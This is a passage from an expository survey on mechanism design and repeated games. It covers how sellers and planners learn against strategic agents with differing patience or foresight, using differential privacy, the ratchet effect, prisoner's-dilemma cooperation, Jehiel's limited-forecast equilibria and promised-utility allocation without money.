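Most of these results assume one buyer with a constant value. When the value varies independently from round to round, Phased with α = 1/2 has regret of order √T + T_γ², and Haghtalab and colleagues later reduced this to √T + T_γ. With a million rounds and T_γ = 100, the patience term falls from 10,000 to 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

A seller can also gain from an equally patient buyer when the buyer's value changes over time. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* cites Battaglini's finding that the best long-term contract is not static when the customer's type changes over time. However, it also describes a result by Balseiro and colleagues that, under certain conditions, a static mechanism is enough for a principal who wants the best worst-case outcome over a set of possible distributions.

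With several bidders, the seller can set a separate reserve price for each and learn from all their bids. *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* studies this case for bidders with fixed values, and defines regret in terms of the bidders' beliefs as well as their preferences. A bidder who refuses a reserve may lose the item to a rival, and a lower reserve helps that bidder only when the rivals' bids are low enough.

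### A seller who cannot commit

Every algorithm so far relies on the seller's promise to follow it. Economists had already studied sellers who make no such promise. Suppose a buyer's value is 0.8 with probability 0.6 and 0.4 otherwise, there are two rounds, and nobody discounts. A seller who can commit charges 0.8 in both rounds and earns 0.96 on average.

Without commitment, the seller will use whatever it learns in the first round to set the second price. If only high-value buyers accept a first price above 0.4, an acceptance reveals the value, and the second price will be 0.8. If a refusal convinces the seller that the value is low, the second price will be 0.4, which gives a high-value buyer a gain of 0.4. Accepting a first price above 0.4 gains the buyer less than that, so high-value buyers cannot all accept. In equilibrium, at most a third of them do, and the seller earns at most 0.64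 over the two rounds. The seller can earn 0.88 by charging everyone 0.4 in the first round, learning nothing, and charging 0.8 in the second.

This is the ratchet effect in a sales setting. In 1988, Hart and Tirole analysed longer games of this kind, in which a buyer rents a good from period to period. When the game is long and both sides are patient, the seller charges the low price until shortly before the end. In the example, the seller earns about 40 this way over 100 rounds, compared with 48 under commitment. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* cites similar results for production by Freixas and colleagues and by Laffont and Tirole.

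Commitment lets the seller promise to ignore what it learns, which is all it needs against an equally patient buyer. Against a less patient buyer, the seller can promise to use the information only partly. In the two-round schedule above, it promises a price of 0.336 after a refusal. The refusal reveals that the buyer's value is below 0.563, so a seller that could reconsider would charge about 0.28. Buyers who expected that price would refuse the first offer more often.

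## When one agent has little influence on later rules

Delay protects a designer only if agents discount future payoffs. The designer can defend even against agents who do not discount by making later rules depend so weakly on any one report that a lie barely changes them. This is easiest with many participants, because each report is then a small part of the data, but it usually takes deliberate randomness as well.

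### A limit on what one report can change

Computer scientists measure this kind of influence with differential privacy, which they developed to protect the people whose records go into published statistics. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one entry in its data never multiplies the probability of any set of results by more than e^ε. For two data sets D and D′ that differ in one entry, and any set of results S,

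Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.001, if a price has a 20% chance of being chosen after an honest report, its chance after a lie is between 19.98% and 20.02%. Only a randomised algorithm can achieve this while still responding to reports, because a deterministic one would change some price's probability from 0 to 1.

In a repeated mechanism the entries are reports and the results are everything that happens later. Suppose an agent's later payoffs are never negative and add up to at most M. Its expected later payoff is the sum, over all possible futures, of each future's probability times its payoff. A lie multiplies each probability by at most e^ε, so it multiplies the expected payoff by at most e^ε too, whichever futures the agent prefers. Therefore

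later gain from one lie ≤ (e^ε − 1) × M.

With ε = 0.001 and 100 later rounds worth at most 1 each, the gain is at most about 0.1 (0.001 × 100). This bound has no discount factor, so it applies to a full-horizon agent. Many algorithms satisfy a looser definition that adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side of the inequality, which adds at most δM to the gain.

### Small gains and large lies

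An agent that can gain only 0.1 by lying may still lie, since it has almost nothing at stake either way. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011) points out that differential privacy makes the gain from telling the truth just as small as the gain from lying, and that in some cases misreporting is even a dominant strategy.

The designer therefore has to make lying costly in the same round. A seller can do this by occasionally, with probability ρ, drawing a price uniformly between 0 and 1 and hiding it until the buyer has bid. A bid that differs from the buyer's value by d hurts the buyer only if the price lands between the two. This happens with probability d and loses the buyer d/2 on average, so the lie costs ρd²/2 on average.

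With ρ = 0.1, even the largest possible lie, d = 1, costs the buyer only 0.05. The buyer might gain 0.1 from lying, so the two safeguards together don't rule out any lie. A lie of 0.1 costs 0.0005, so to limit lies to that size, the seller needs ε = 0.000005, which is 200 times smaller than before.

### Reserve prices in a large market

*Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2018) combines the two safeguards. In its basic model, one bidder arrives each day for T days, bids without seeing the price, and buys if the bid is at least the price. The same bidder may return on up to τ days, with a different value each time. The values may follow any pattern.

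An obvious pricing rule, charging whatever price would have earned the most from past bids, fails here because bidders can work out today's price. A bidder who values the item below that price loses nothing by bidding 0, and one who wants to buy it can bid exactly the price. As a result, the price may end up close to 0.

In Huang and colleagues' mechanism, the seller uses a grid of prices spaced α apart. With probability α, it picks one at random. Otherwise, it adds noise to each price's record so far and charges the price with the best noisy record. Each record is a running total, so an early bid counts in every later total, and adding separate noise to each total would require noise of order √T/ε. The seller instead keeps noisy subtotals for blocks of days. For example, the total for 14 days combines the subtotals for days 1–8, 9–12 and 13–14. Each bid enters only about log T subtotals,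 so noise of order 1/ε is enough, ignoring logarithmic factors.

A bidder who lies today will see different prices later and may then bid differently, so more than one entry in the data can change. Noisy records therefore do not immediately bound the gain from lying. Huang and colleagues handle this by fixing the bidder's whole later plan, meaning how it would respond to anything it might see. Everything after today is then a fixed procedure applied to the noisy subtotals, and further processing cannot increase a report's influence. The bound holds for every plan, including the best one.

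This step works only if other bidders cannot see today's bid or its result. If they could, they might react to it directly, and noise in the seller's records would not prevent that. Bidders in the model know only their own past bids and outcomes.

Huang and colleagues show that a lie larger than 2α costs the bidder at least α³/2 and gains them at most 2ετ later. Setting ε = α³/(4τ) therefore keeps every equilibrium bid within 2α of the bidder's value. The noise costs the seller revenue of order 1/ε, or τ/α³. Once T reaches about τ/α⁴, this loss is no more than the αT lost to the grid and the random prices. With the best choice of α, regret is of order τ^(1/4) × T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms.

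This is the large-market case, in which τ must be a vanishing share of T. If no bidder appears on more than 100 of a million days, α is about 0.1 and the seller loses roughly 100,000, when selling every unit at the top price of 1 would earn a million. An impatient bidder may come every day, and T_γ then replaces τ in the bound. If a discounting buyer's values come from a fixed distribution, delay gives much lower regret, about 1,100 for the same numbers. Huang and colleagues have a larger regret bound because they allow any sequence of values and their method also covers bidders who do not discount.

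When n bidders compete for m copies each day, a bid also changes what rivals win and pay that day, and rivals see their own results. Huang and colleagues therefore use joint differential privacy, which limits how much an agent's bid affects everyone else's outcomes. It does not limit the bid's effect on the agent's own outcome, because otherwise a high bid could not win.

The theorem proves that such learning is possible in this case, but its guarantee requires markets so large that an auctioneer could hardly rely on it. To keep the loss to about α per copy, m must be at least of order √(τn)/α³. For there to be fewer copies than bidders, n must then exceed τ/α⁶. With τ = 100 and α = 0.1, that is 100 million bidders a day, before counting constants and logarithms.

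### A learner mixed with a rule that penalises lying

Huh and Kandasamy extend the approach beyond auctions and obtain exact truth-telling. In each round, with probability 1 − λ, their designer uses a rule chosen by Hedge, a standard learning algorithm that picks each candidate rule with probability proportional to e^(η × past score). When η is small, one report barely changes these probabilities. With probability λ, the designer instead uses a rule under which any lie leaves the agent worse off.

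The idea of this penalising rule comes from *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2010). Its version picks an outcome at random, ignoring the reports, and then forces each agent to use the response that would be best for it if its report were true.

Huh and Kandasamy construct such a rule for a cluster of k processors shared by n users. Each user needs a certain number of processors for a job and gets no value from fewer. The rule picks one user at random and grants the b processors it asked for with probability 1 − b/(2k), and none otherwise. A user that asks for too few gains nothing, and each extra processor it requests lowers its chance of a grant by 1/(2k) if it is picked. Any lie therefore lowers the user's expected payoff by at least β = 1/(2nk).

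Hedge satisfies only a weak form of privacy. One report has little effect on the rule in any single round, but its effects on a long sequence of rules could add up. Huh and Kandasamy address this by starting with the agent's last lie. All the agent's later reports are truthful, so correcting that lie changes just one entry in the data for each later round. By correcting it, the agent loses a small multiple of η per later round but avoids the penalty λβ. If the penalty exceeds the total loss, the agent does better to correct the lie. The same argument then applies to the lie before it, and so on until no lies are left.

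The penalty is large enough if λβ ≥ 16ηL. L measures how far ahead the agents look. For each agent, it is at most the smaller of the agent's effective horizon and the number of rounds it takes part in. The designer's regret is of order (log of the number of candidate rules + 1/β) × √(LT).

These formulas also show how slowly the designer learns. Take five users, ten processors and γ = 0.9, so that β = 0.01 and L = 10. To use the penalising rule in only a tenth of the rounds, the designer must keep η at or below 0.00000625. There are 1,001 ways to split ten processors among five users, and Hedge's own regret bound for choosing among them, ln(1,001)/η, is about 1.1 million, so the guarantee is of little use for games shorter than a million rounds.

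Truth-telling is an equilibrium here even if everyone can see all past reports, because honest agents do not react to what they see. Less honest equilibria may also exist. The exact result holds only if the set of possible types is discrete, since with continuous values an agent would lose almost nothing by telling a very small lie.

*Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing* gives a regret guarantee that holds in every Nash equilibrium when buyers submit sealed bids against a hidden price. The seller learns only from a few secretly selected rounds. If a bid has a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, a lie can gain the buyer at most a thousandth of the later payoff at stake, which is again 0.1 in the 100-round example. Occasional random prices penalize large lies. The seller can use any standard learning algorithm without adding noise to it, but has less data. The part of the regret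 bound that depends on patience grows like √(γ/(1−γ)), so the guarantee disappears as γ approaches 1.

### When current actions have no later effect

At ε = 0, the bound on the later gain is zero. Collina, Gupta and Roth (2024) prove a result of this kind for contracts in *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents*. In their running example, a college endowment hires a fund manager each round and pays a fee that depends on the return. The managers choose how much effort to put in and give every round equal weight. If the endowment guarantees one manager the same contract for all T rounds, then in every equilibrium that manager chooses the effort that is best for the current round alone.

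The reason is the same as for a fixed-window agent under a frozen rule. The manager's effort affects only the current round's payoff, so a worse choice at any point it might reach lowers its expected total payoff.

The proof assumes that the endowment keeps the manager and the contract whatever the results, that the manager's effort does not affect future market conditions, and that the manager gives every sequence of market conditions positive probability. Without the last assumption, the manager could plan a foolish choice for a sequence it considers impossible and expect to lose nothing.

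The result holds for every equilibrium partly because no rival can respond to the manager, whereas bidders who take turns winning under a frozen auction rule can respond to each other.

The designer does not always want one-round behaviour. If the endowment favours managers with better past returns, they work at least as hard as they do under the guarantee. This holds at least in the equilibria Collina and colleagues study, where managers do not react to one another's past actions.

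### Long stays, groups and visible actions

An agent who stays longer can gain more from lying. At ε = 0.001, an agent with 10,000 later rounds could gain up to 10 from one lie. The designer can compensate with a smaller ε, but that requires more noise. For a bidder who appears every day and does not discount, τ equals T, and the noise in Huang and colleagues' algorithm could cost more than the seller's entire revenue. A better algorithm would not help, because the lower bound of T/12 applies to such a bidder. Low influence can therefore replace impatience only when each agent takes part in a small share of the rounds.

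A group can influence later rules more than any one member can. If 100 buyers all understate their values, they can multiply the probability of a later outcome by e^(100ε), or about 1.105 at ε = 0.001. Over 100 later rounds, each member might gain up to 10.5 instead of 0.1, while still losing the same amount from its own lie. Equilibrium results do not rule this out, because they consider only one agent changing its strategy at a time. A single firm that bids through 100 accounts has the same influence, so a designer who counts accounts instead of owners will set ε too high.

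One participant among many can still have a large influence. If everyone can see each action exactly, one player's action may hardly affect the others' payoffs and still provoke a response from all of them. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, study players who see only noisy signals of what the others did. If those signals are differentially private with small enough parameters, then for any fixed discount factor every equilibrium consists of near-best responses to the current round. They argue that such signals arise naturally in many large games.

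When infinitely many players see only the overall pattern of play, they don't respond to what one player does. In *Discrete Mean Field Games* (2019), a single player can therefore break a cooperative arrangement without the population acting against that player.

Large finite groups can behave differently. *Folk Theorems for Social Learning* (2026) studies players who learn from one another's actions but cannot directly reward or punish anyone. A player may still act on private information now to encourage others to act on theirs later. With many patient players, this supports a very wide range of equilibrium payoffs. A designer who relies on low influence therefore has to control what participants can observe, even in a large group.

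## Cooperation in repeated games under different horizons

Participants who can see each other's actions can reward and punish them even if the designer never changes a rule. For example, bidders may take turns winning, or firms may avoid undercutting one another. Whether such an arrangement lasts depends on how far ahead the participants look, but longer foresight doesn't always help. Players who give full weight to the next 100 rounds may be unable to cooperate in a game where players with an effective horizon of two and a half rounds can.

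### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The game is symmetric, so the table gives only one player's payoffs.

| Own choice | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns a player 2 more than cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 1 more if the other defects. A one-round player therefore always defects, and two such players earn 1 each when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. Cooperation here means cooperation between the players, which may be bad for the designer. In an auction, for example, bidders could cooperate by keeping their bids low.

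Now suppose the rounds never end and both players discount by γ. Under grim punishment, each player cooperates until someone defects, and from then on both defect in every round. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1−γ). Defecting now is worth 5 in this round and 1 in every later round, or 5 + γ/(1−γ). Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1−γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1−γ), that is, when γ ≥ 0.5.

The threat is credible because defecting is the best reply to a player who will defect. It is also the harshest threat possible, since a player can always secure 1 per round by defecting. If γ is below 0.5, no strategy can make both players cooperate in every round.

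With γ = 0.6, the effective horizon is only 2.5 rounds, but the players can still cooperate because cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting is worth 6.5.

Patience makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because the game has other equilibria. Always defecting is an equilibrium at every γ. Taking turns to defect while the other player cooperates is also an equilibrium if γ is at least 0.25. This works at a lower γ than full cooperation because the player whose turn it is to earn 0 can gain only 1 by deviating. Folk theorems generalise this by showing that sufficiently patient players can sustain any average payoffs that the game can produce and that give each player more than it could secure alone.

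### Unravelling within a window

Suppose instead that both players have the same fixed window of 100 rounds and count every round in it fully. In round 100 neither counts anything that comes later, so both defect whatever has happened before. In round 99 both know that nothing they do can change round 100, so they defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to round 1. Each player earns 100 over the window instead of the 300 they would earn by always cooperating, and the same thing happens in the next window.

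The two results differ because of how the weight on the future changes over time. A player who defects gains 2 now and loses 2 in each later round, so cooperation requires the later rounds to have a total weight of at least 1. For a discounted player with γ = 0.6, that weight is 1.5 in every round. For the fixed-window player, it falls from 99 in the first round of the window to 0 in the last. It is below 1 only in the last round, but both players know that round is coming, so cooperation fails in all the earlier rounds too.

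A full-horizon player in a game of known length is in the same position, with the whole game as its window. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, state the standard result that if players repeat a game like the prisoner's dilemma any finite number of times, the only equilibrium outcome is for everyone to defect in every round. Discounting doesn't change this, so players with γ = 0.6 also defect throughout if they know which round is the last. But if γ is the chance that the game continues after each round, the same players can cooperate in a game that lasts 2.5 rounds on average, because they never know that a round is the last.

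### Exchanging information without talking

The same contrast appears in a game where neither player's action affects the other's payoff. *Strategic Information Exchange* (Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, 2018) gives an example with two biased coins, each tossed once at the start and each with a 2/3 chance of landing on its likelier side. In every round, each player guesses how its own coin landed and earns 1 if the guess is right. The players don't observe their payoffs and cannot talk, but each has seen the other's coin and can see the other's guesses.

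A player can share what it knows only through its guesses. For example, it can guess the less likely side of its own coin when the other player's coin landed on that side. This lowers its chance of being right in that round from 2/3 to 1/3, so it loses 1/3 on average. It will accept this loss only if it expects useful information in return.

If the game has a known last round, nobody wants to be the last to give something away, so nobody starts. Rosenberg and colleagues prove that the players then earn exactly 2/3 per round, the same as if they considered only the current round. The same reasoning applies to players who share a fixed window.

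When the rounds never end and the players are patient, equilibria exist in which each earns close to 1 per round. The players reveal most of what they know early and leave a little for later, because a player who already knows how its coin landed has no reason to give up payoff for more information. The later disclosures compensate each player for the payoff it has already given up. Rosenberg and colleagues prove by construction that this exchange can go on forever, even though the total amount of information is limited and a player discloses only if the information it expects in return is worth at least the payoff it gives up.

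### When finite windows allow cooperation

Cooperation unravels only if the players share a last round, so offsetting their windows by one round can prevent it. Suppose the game has no known end, player A's windows end in rounds 100, 200 and so on, and player B's end in rounds 101, 201 and so on. The players agree to cooperate, except that each may defect in the last round of its own window. After any other defection, both defect forever.

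In round 100, A defects and B is supposed to cooperate. B earns 0 in that round and 5 in the next, when its turn to defect comes. If B defected in round 100, it would earn 1 in each round. In round 101, A accepts a payoff of 0 because it has just entered a new window and has 99 more rounds of payoffs to protect. Each player earns 299 per full window, almost as much as from constant cooperation. Misaligned windows weaken a frozen rule, as an earlier section showed, and here they also make it easier for participants to collude.

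Cooperation is also possible in a shared window if the one-round game has more than one equilibrium. Suppose each player can also withdraw for a round and earn 0, while a player who stays when the other withdraws earns −1. The one-round game now has a second equilibrium, in which both withdraw and earn 0. The players can agree to cooperate through round 97 and defect in the last three rounds, but to withdraw for the rest of the window if either defects early. A player who defects in round 97 gains 2 in that round but loses 1 in each of the last three, so cooperating is better. Each player earns 294 over the window.

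The threat works in the last rounds because mutual defection and mutual withdrawal are both equilibria there, and the players can choose between them based on earlier behaviour. Benoit and Krishna showed in 1985 that if every player has at least two different equilibrium payoffs in the one-round game, then, under a further mild condition, a long enough finite game can come close to any average payoff that the folk theorem allows. The bidders who took turns in a two-round window of second-price auctions also relied on the auction having several equilibria in a single round. A designer who counts on short windows to prevent collusion should therefore check that the stage mechanism has only one equilibrium.

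In Milchtaich and Weiss's model, cooperating gradually makes defection less attractive, until a player no longer gains by defecting alone. Players may then cooperate in the late rounds if they have cooperated before. This gives them something to lose if they defect early, much as the option to withdraw does.

Uncertainty about the last round can also help. Heller (2015) studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma of uncertain length in which each player chooses how far in advance to learn when the game will end. Each player also has some chance of observing the other's choice. If this chance is neither too small nor too large, a stable population contains both players who look one step ahead and players who look three steps ahead, and they play efficiently in the early rounds. Evolution favours limited foresight in this population even though longer foresight is no harder to acquire.

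Some researchers instead question whether people reason back from a distant last round. Sakahara and Sato (2025), in *Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon*, discuss Reinhard Selten's example of a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of many cities, one after another. In the last city the chain would rather share the market than start a price war, so the competitor enters, and the same reasoning then applies in every earlier city. Intuitively, though, the chain should fight the first few competitors to scare off the rest. Sakahara and Sato use a number system in which some very large numbers can't be told apart, just as most people couldn't tell a pile of a billion banknotes from one with a single note more. They obtain new equilibria that fit intuition better. But these equilibria depend on assumptions about how players perceive time and evaluate payoffs, so the approach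 is better at explaining behavior than at predicting it.

### Moving windows

A moving-window player never reaches a last round, so there is no final round from which cooperation can unravel. Suppose both players count the current round and the next two, and use grim punishment. Within the window, cooperating earns 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 and defecting earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. If the window includes only one later round, both choices earn 6, which is just enough to sustain cooperation. This assumes each player correctly predicts its own later choices.

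The table compares players who choose simultaneously and receive the original payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The game repeats forever in every row except the last.

| Both players are | Weight on all later rounds | Can both cooperate in every round? |
|---|---|---|
| One-round | 0 | No |
| Discounted, γ = 0.4 | 0.67 | No |
| Discounted, γ = 0.6 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Fixed-window, same 100 rounds | 99 at first, then falling to 0 | No |
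| Moving-window, two later rounds | 2 | Yes |
| Full-horizon, 10,000 rounds | 9,999 at first, then falling to 0 | No |

Philippe Jehiel developed the main theory of moving-window players in games. *Limited horizon forecast in repeated alternate games* (Jehiel, 1995) studies two players who take turns to move. Each action stays in force for two rounds, until the same player's next turn, and each round's payoffs depend on the two actions in force. Player i forecasts the next n_i moves, including its own, and chooses the action with the highest average payoff over that horizon. *Bounded rationality in a dynamic alternate game* (Espinosa-Avila and Hernández-Quiroz, 2013) explains that the player does not know what happens after that horizon, and that the average over the forecast is a reasonable guide to the long run because the game stays the same over time.

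In equilibrium, the forecasts must be correct, including those about what would follow actions that the player never takes. An equilibrium always exists, and players can construct it backwards because the forecasts at later moves determine the choices at the move before. Only finitely many forecasts are possible, so they eventually repeat, which makes every equilibrium cyclical.

The length of players' memory does not affect the result, as long as it is finite and no two sequences of actions give exactly the same payoff. Suppose everyone remembers the last ten moves. The current player remembers one move that the next player will have forgotten. That move affects neither future behaviour nor future payoffs, so the current player has no reason to respond to it. Everyone therefore responds to at most nine moves, and by the same argument to at most eight, until only the other player's latest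 move matters. The argument fails when players move simultaneously, because both remember the same rounds and each may respond to an old move because the other does. This is why grim punishment works in the table above but not in Jehiel's alternating game.

### When less foresight helps

The prisoner's dilemma changes a great deal when players take turns. In one version, a player earns 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 3.5 by defecting against a cooperator and 0.5 by cooperating with a defector. The table shows what a player expects to earn over its horizon from cooperating and from defecting, if both players use tit-for-tat afterwards, each copying the other's latest move.

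| Other's latest move | Own choice | Forecasting one move | Forecasting two moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 3.5 + 2 = 5.5 | 3.5 + 2 + 2 = 7.5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 | 0.5 + 3 + 3 = 6.5 |
| Defect | Defect | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |

Players who forecast one move do best by copying the other's latest move, so tit-for-tat is an equilibrium and they cooperate. Players who forecast two moves would rather forgive a defection, because they count more of the cooperation that follows. But if nobody punishes defection, nothing deters it, and the only equilibrium left is for both to defect at every move. Lilico (2003), in *Limited Foresight*, lists among Jehiel's findings that players can sometimes do better with a shorter horizon.

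With the original payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, players who respond only to the latest move always defect, however far ahead they forecast. Defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. Any future benefit large enough to make a player cooperate with a cooperator would therefore also make it cooperate with a defector, so no player ever punishes defection.

Jehiel later reached a much more optimistic result by changing what players think about the rounds they can't forecast. *Repeated Games and Limited Forecasting* (Jehiel, 1998) gives players a vague view of those rounds instead of leaving them out. In *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation* (Jehiel, 2001), a player's assessment of what follows the forecast depends on a "state of mind" that varies at random. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this model sometimes leads both players to always cooperate, and it rules out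 both always defecting.

This result reverses the usual conclusion, since always defecting is an equilibrium for discounted players at every γ. It is also an equilibrium for moving-window players who ignore everything beyond the window, so the result depends on the random assessment of later rounds as well as on the short forecast. Jehiel (2003), in *Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Learning*, says this randomness reflects the players' "noisy attitude" towards what they can't predict. A designer who knows only that participants plan a few rounds ahead cannot conclude that they will cooperate.

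### How players could come to forecast correctly

Jehiel argues that players with limited foresight always forecast correctly within their horizon because they learn from experience. In *Learning to Play Limited Forecast Equilibria* (Jehiel, 1998), each player starts with a finite list of forecasting rules, ranked by plausibility. The player acts on the most plausible rule, waits to see the moves it was meant to predict, and then lowers the rank of rules that were wrong. Occasionally, a player chooses an action at random by mistake.

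These mistakes are essential because players could otherwise settle into a pattern where they forecast correctly what follows the actions they take but not the actions they never try. In Jehiel's example, player 1 keeps playing Up because it believes that Down would make player 2 play Right, when player 2 would actually play Left. After player 1 plays Down by mistake twice, both players may change their forecasts and move to an equilibrium in which player 1 plays Down.

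A single mistake can reveal a wrong forecast, but it takes several in quick succession to discredit a correct one. As mistakes become rarer, such clusters become rarer even faster, so players spend almost all their time in equilibria where every forecast is correct. Jehiel proves this assuming that each player's list includes all cyclical rules up to a certain length, which can be a great many rules. The theorem describes the long run, which may be very long when mistakes are rare, so it suits an advertiser who bids every second much better than a supplier who bids once a year.

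### Objections to Jehiel's model

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein objected that players in Jehiel's model take their own future behaviour as given, although they can influence it. He also criticised the alternative, in which players plan over the whole window and may later change their minds. Such players know what everyone else will do but can be wrong about their own future actions.

Lilico shows the difference between a naive planner and a player of Jehiel's kind with an example in which a single player sees one round ahead. The player can stop at once and earn 1, or continue for 0 and choose again. The second choice is between 0 and a payoff of 2 that leads to an unavoidable loss of 3 a round later. A naive planner continues because it sees the 2, then notices the loss, changes its mind and ends up with 0. A player of Jehiel's kind stops at once and earns 1 because it knows from experience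 that it would turn down the 2, though not why.

Knowing its own future behaviour can also lower a player's payoff. In another of Lilico's examples, slightly altered here to avoid a tie, a player can stop in any of three rounds for 2.1 or continue for 1. The naive planner again sees one round ahead. It continues twice because each time it plans to stop in the next round, and it earns 1 + 1 + 2.1 = 4.1. Jehiel's player knows in the first round that it would continue in the second, so it expects continuing to earn only 1 + 1 = 2 within its window. It therefore stops immediately and earns 2.1.

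Lilico answers Rubinstein by proving that Jehiel's equilibrium has an equivalent form in which players do control their actions over the whole window, but consider only plans they will not later abandon. He also proposes a refinement in which players plan as far ahead as they can without changing their minds, and forecast their own behaviour only beyond that point.

One of Lilico's own objections is harder to answer. Players in the model have learned exactly how everyone behaves within the horizon, but they seem to have forgotten the payoffs that came after it. A player with enough experience to predict the next five rounds perfectly has probably also noticed what usually happens in the sixth. The model is more convincing for someone who can't keep track of distant consequences than for someone who has played the same short game many times.

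Jehiel's equilibrium also leaves out reasoning about how far ahead the other player sees. Turrini's *Computing rational decisions in extensive games with limited foresight* (2018) adds beliefs about the opponent's foresight, so a chess player can set a trap for an opponent who looks fewer moves ahead. However, players in this model can't believe that an opponent sees something they don't, so a beginner can't allow for an expert's greater foresight. Rampal's *Limited Foresight Equilibrium* (2022) models finite games in which players are uncertain about their opponents' foresight.

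### Foresight in a large economy

In all these games, looking ahead matters because another player may react. In an economy with very many agents, no single agent can provoke a reaction, but each must still predict prices that depend on what everyone does. Under the usual assumption of full foresight, an agent must predict how the distribution of wealth will change, which is too hard to compute even in fairly simple models.

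Islah and Light define an equilibrium for agents who forecast economic variables for N periods and treat them as constant afterwards. In this equilibrium, each agent makes the best decisions it can given its forecasts, the distribution of wealth changes as those decisions and the economy's random shocks imply, and the forecasts for the next N periods agree with that change. With N = 1, for example, agents have one forecast of next year's interest rate for a boom and another for a recession.

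Foresight can change outcomes even when agents neither cooperate nor punish. In Islah and Light's simulations, agents who look further ahead respond to more anticipated changes, which makes interest rates and other variables fluctuate more. This makes the economy harder to predict, so forecast errors at first grow as foresight increases. The errors must eventually shrink, because as foresight becomes unlimited the model approaches the standard one, in which agents predict correctly.

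## Mechanisms that reward and punish through later rounds

Buyers who care about later rounds are a threat to a seller who learns from past sales, but a designer who cannot charge for what it hands out needs agents to care about them. A food bank, or a company dividing its own computing cluster among its staff, usually won't sell to the highest bidder. It can reward or punish agents only by giving or withholding the resource itself, mostly in later rounds, so an agent who ignores those rounds has no reason to be honest.

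### Two rounds without money

Suppose a planner gives one resource to agent A or agent B in each of two rounds. In each round, each agent privately values it at 0.2 or 1 with equal probability, independently across agents and rounds. Giving it to whoever values it more would yield 0.8 per round on average. But if there were only one round, both agents would always claim 1, and the planner could do no better than toss a coin, which yields 0.6 on average.

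With two rounds, the planner can reward honest reports in round 1 with chances of getting the resource in round 2. In round 1, it gives the resource to the agent with the higher report and tosses a coin if the reports are equal. In round 2, it ignores new reports and holds a lottery. If the round 1 reports were equal, each agent has a 50% chance of winning. Otherwise, the round 1 winner has a 30% chance and the loser has a 70% chance.

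If B is honest and A's value is 0.2, claiming 1 raises A's chance of winning round 1 by 0.5, a gain of 0.1. It also lowers A's chance in the lottery by 0.2 on average. The resource is worth 0.6 on average, so A loses 0.12γ there. A is therefore honest if γ is at least 0.83. If A's value is 1, claiming 0.2 would lose A 0.5 and gain only 0.12γ.

The planner can also make less patient agents honest by guaranteeing the round 2 resource to the loser of round 1. This raises the loss from lying to 0.3γ, so agents are honest whenever γ is at least 1/3. The two rounds then yield 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, compared with 1.2 from two coin tosses. A one-round agent would still claim 1 every time.

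### Promised utility

In a longer game the planner needs a running account of what it owes. Balseiro, Gurkan and Sun (2019), in *Multiagent Mechanism Design Without Money*, use a method called promised utility. For each agent i, the planner keeps a single number u_i, the average discounted payoff per round that it has promised the agent from now on. Each round has three steps:

1. The agents report their values.
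2. The planner allocates the resource by a rule that depends on the reports and the current promises.
3. The planner sets a new promise w_i for each agent, which becomes u_i in the next round.

The planner must keep its promises on average, so

u_i = E[(1−γ) × (value agent i receives now) + γ × w_i].

If the other agents are truthful, lying must never increase an agent's total expected payoff across current and future rounds. The planner must also be able to deliver the new promises by the same procedure, whatever the agents report. This second condition is the hard one because the planner cannot use money to cover a shortfall, so the promises together cannot exceed what the resource can yield.

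Now suppose both agents' values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. While the promises are equal, the planner gives the resource to the agent with the higher report, so an agent who reports x against an honest rival wins with probability x. To make truthful reporting optimal, a report of x must lower the agent's expected future payoff by x²/2, measured in units of current payoff, compared with a report of 0. An agent with value v then gains vx − x²/2, which is highest at x = v. An agent with value 0.8 gains 0.32 by reporting truthfully and 0.30 by reporting 1. A bidder who bids x against the same rival in a second-price auction would also pay x²/2 on average, but here the agent gives up that amount in future allocations instead of money.

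In Balseiro and colleagues' design, the planner transfers future payoff from one agent to the other. If A reports 0.8 and B reports 0.6, A gets the resource and (0.64 − 0.36)/2 = 0.14 of future payoff moves from A to B. The planner does this by multiplying B's later reports by a factor slightly above 1 before comparing them with A's. A permanent factor of 1.1 would lower A's average payoff from 0.333 to 0.303 and raise B's from 0.333 to 0.362. Because the resource sometimes goes to the agent who values it less, the two together lose 0.0014 per round. A factor of 1.2 moves nearly twice as much payoff but wastes more than three times as much, so small transfers waste little relative to the payoff they move.

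The planner's promises to the agents gradually diverge by chance. Once the promise to one agent is close to zero, the planner stops using reports and holds a lottery with fixed odds in every later round. In simulations by Balseiro and colleagues, this happened after an average of 409 rounds for one discount factor and 1,396 for a higher one. The lottery is quite wasteful, but more patient agents reach it later.

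### How the loss shrinks with patience

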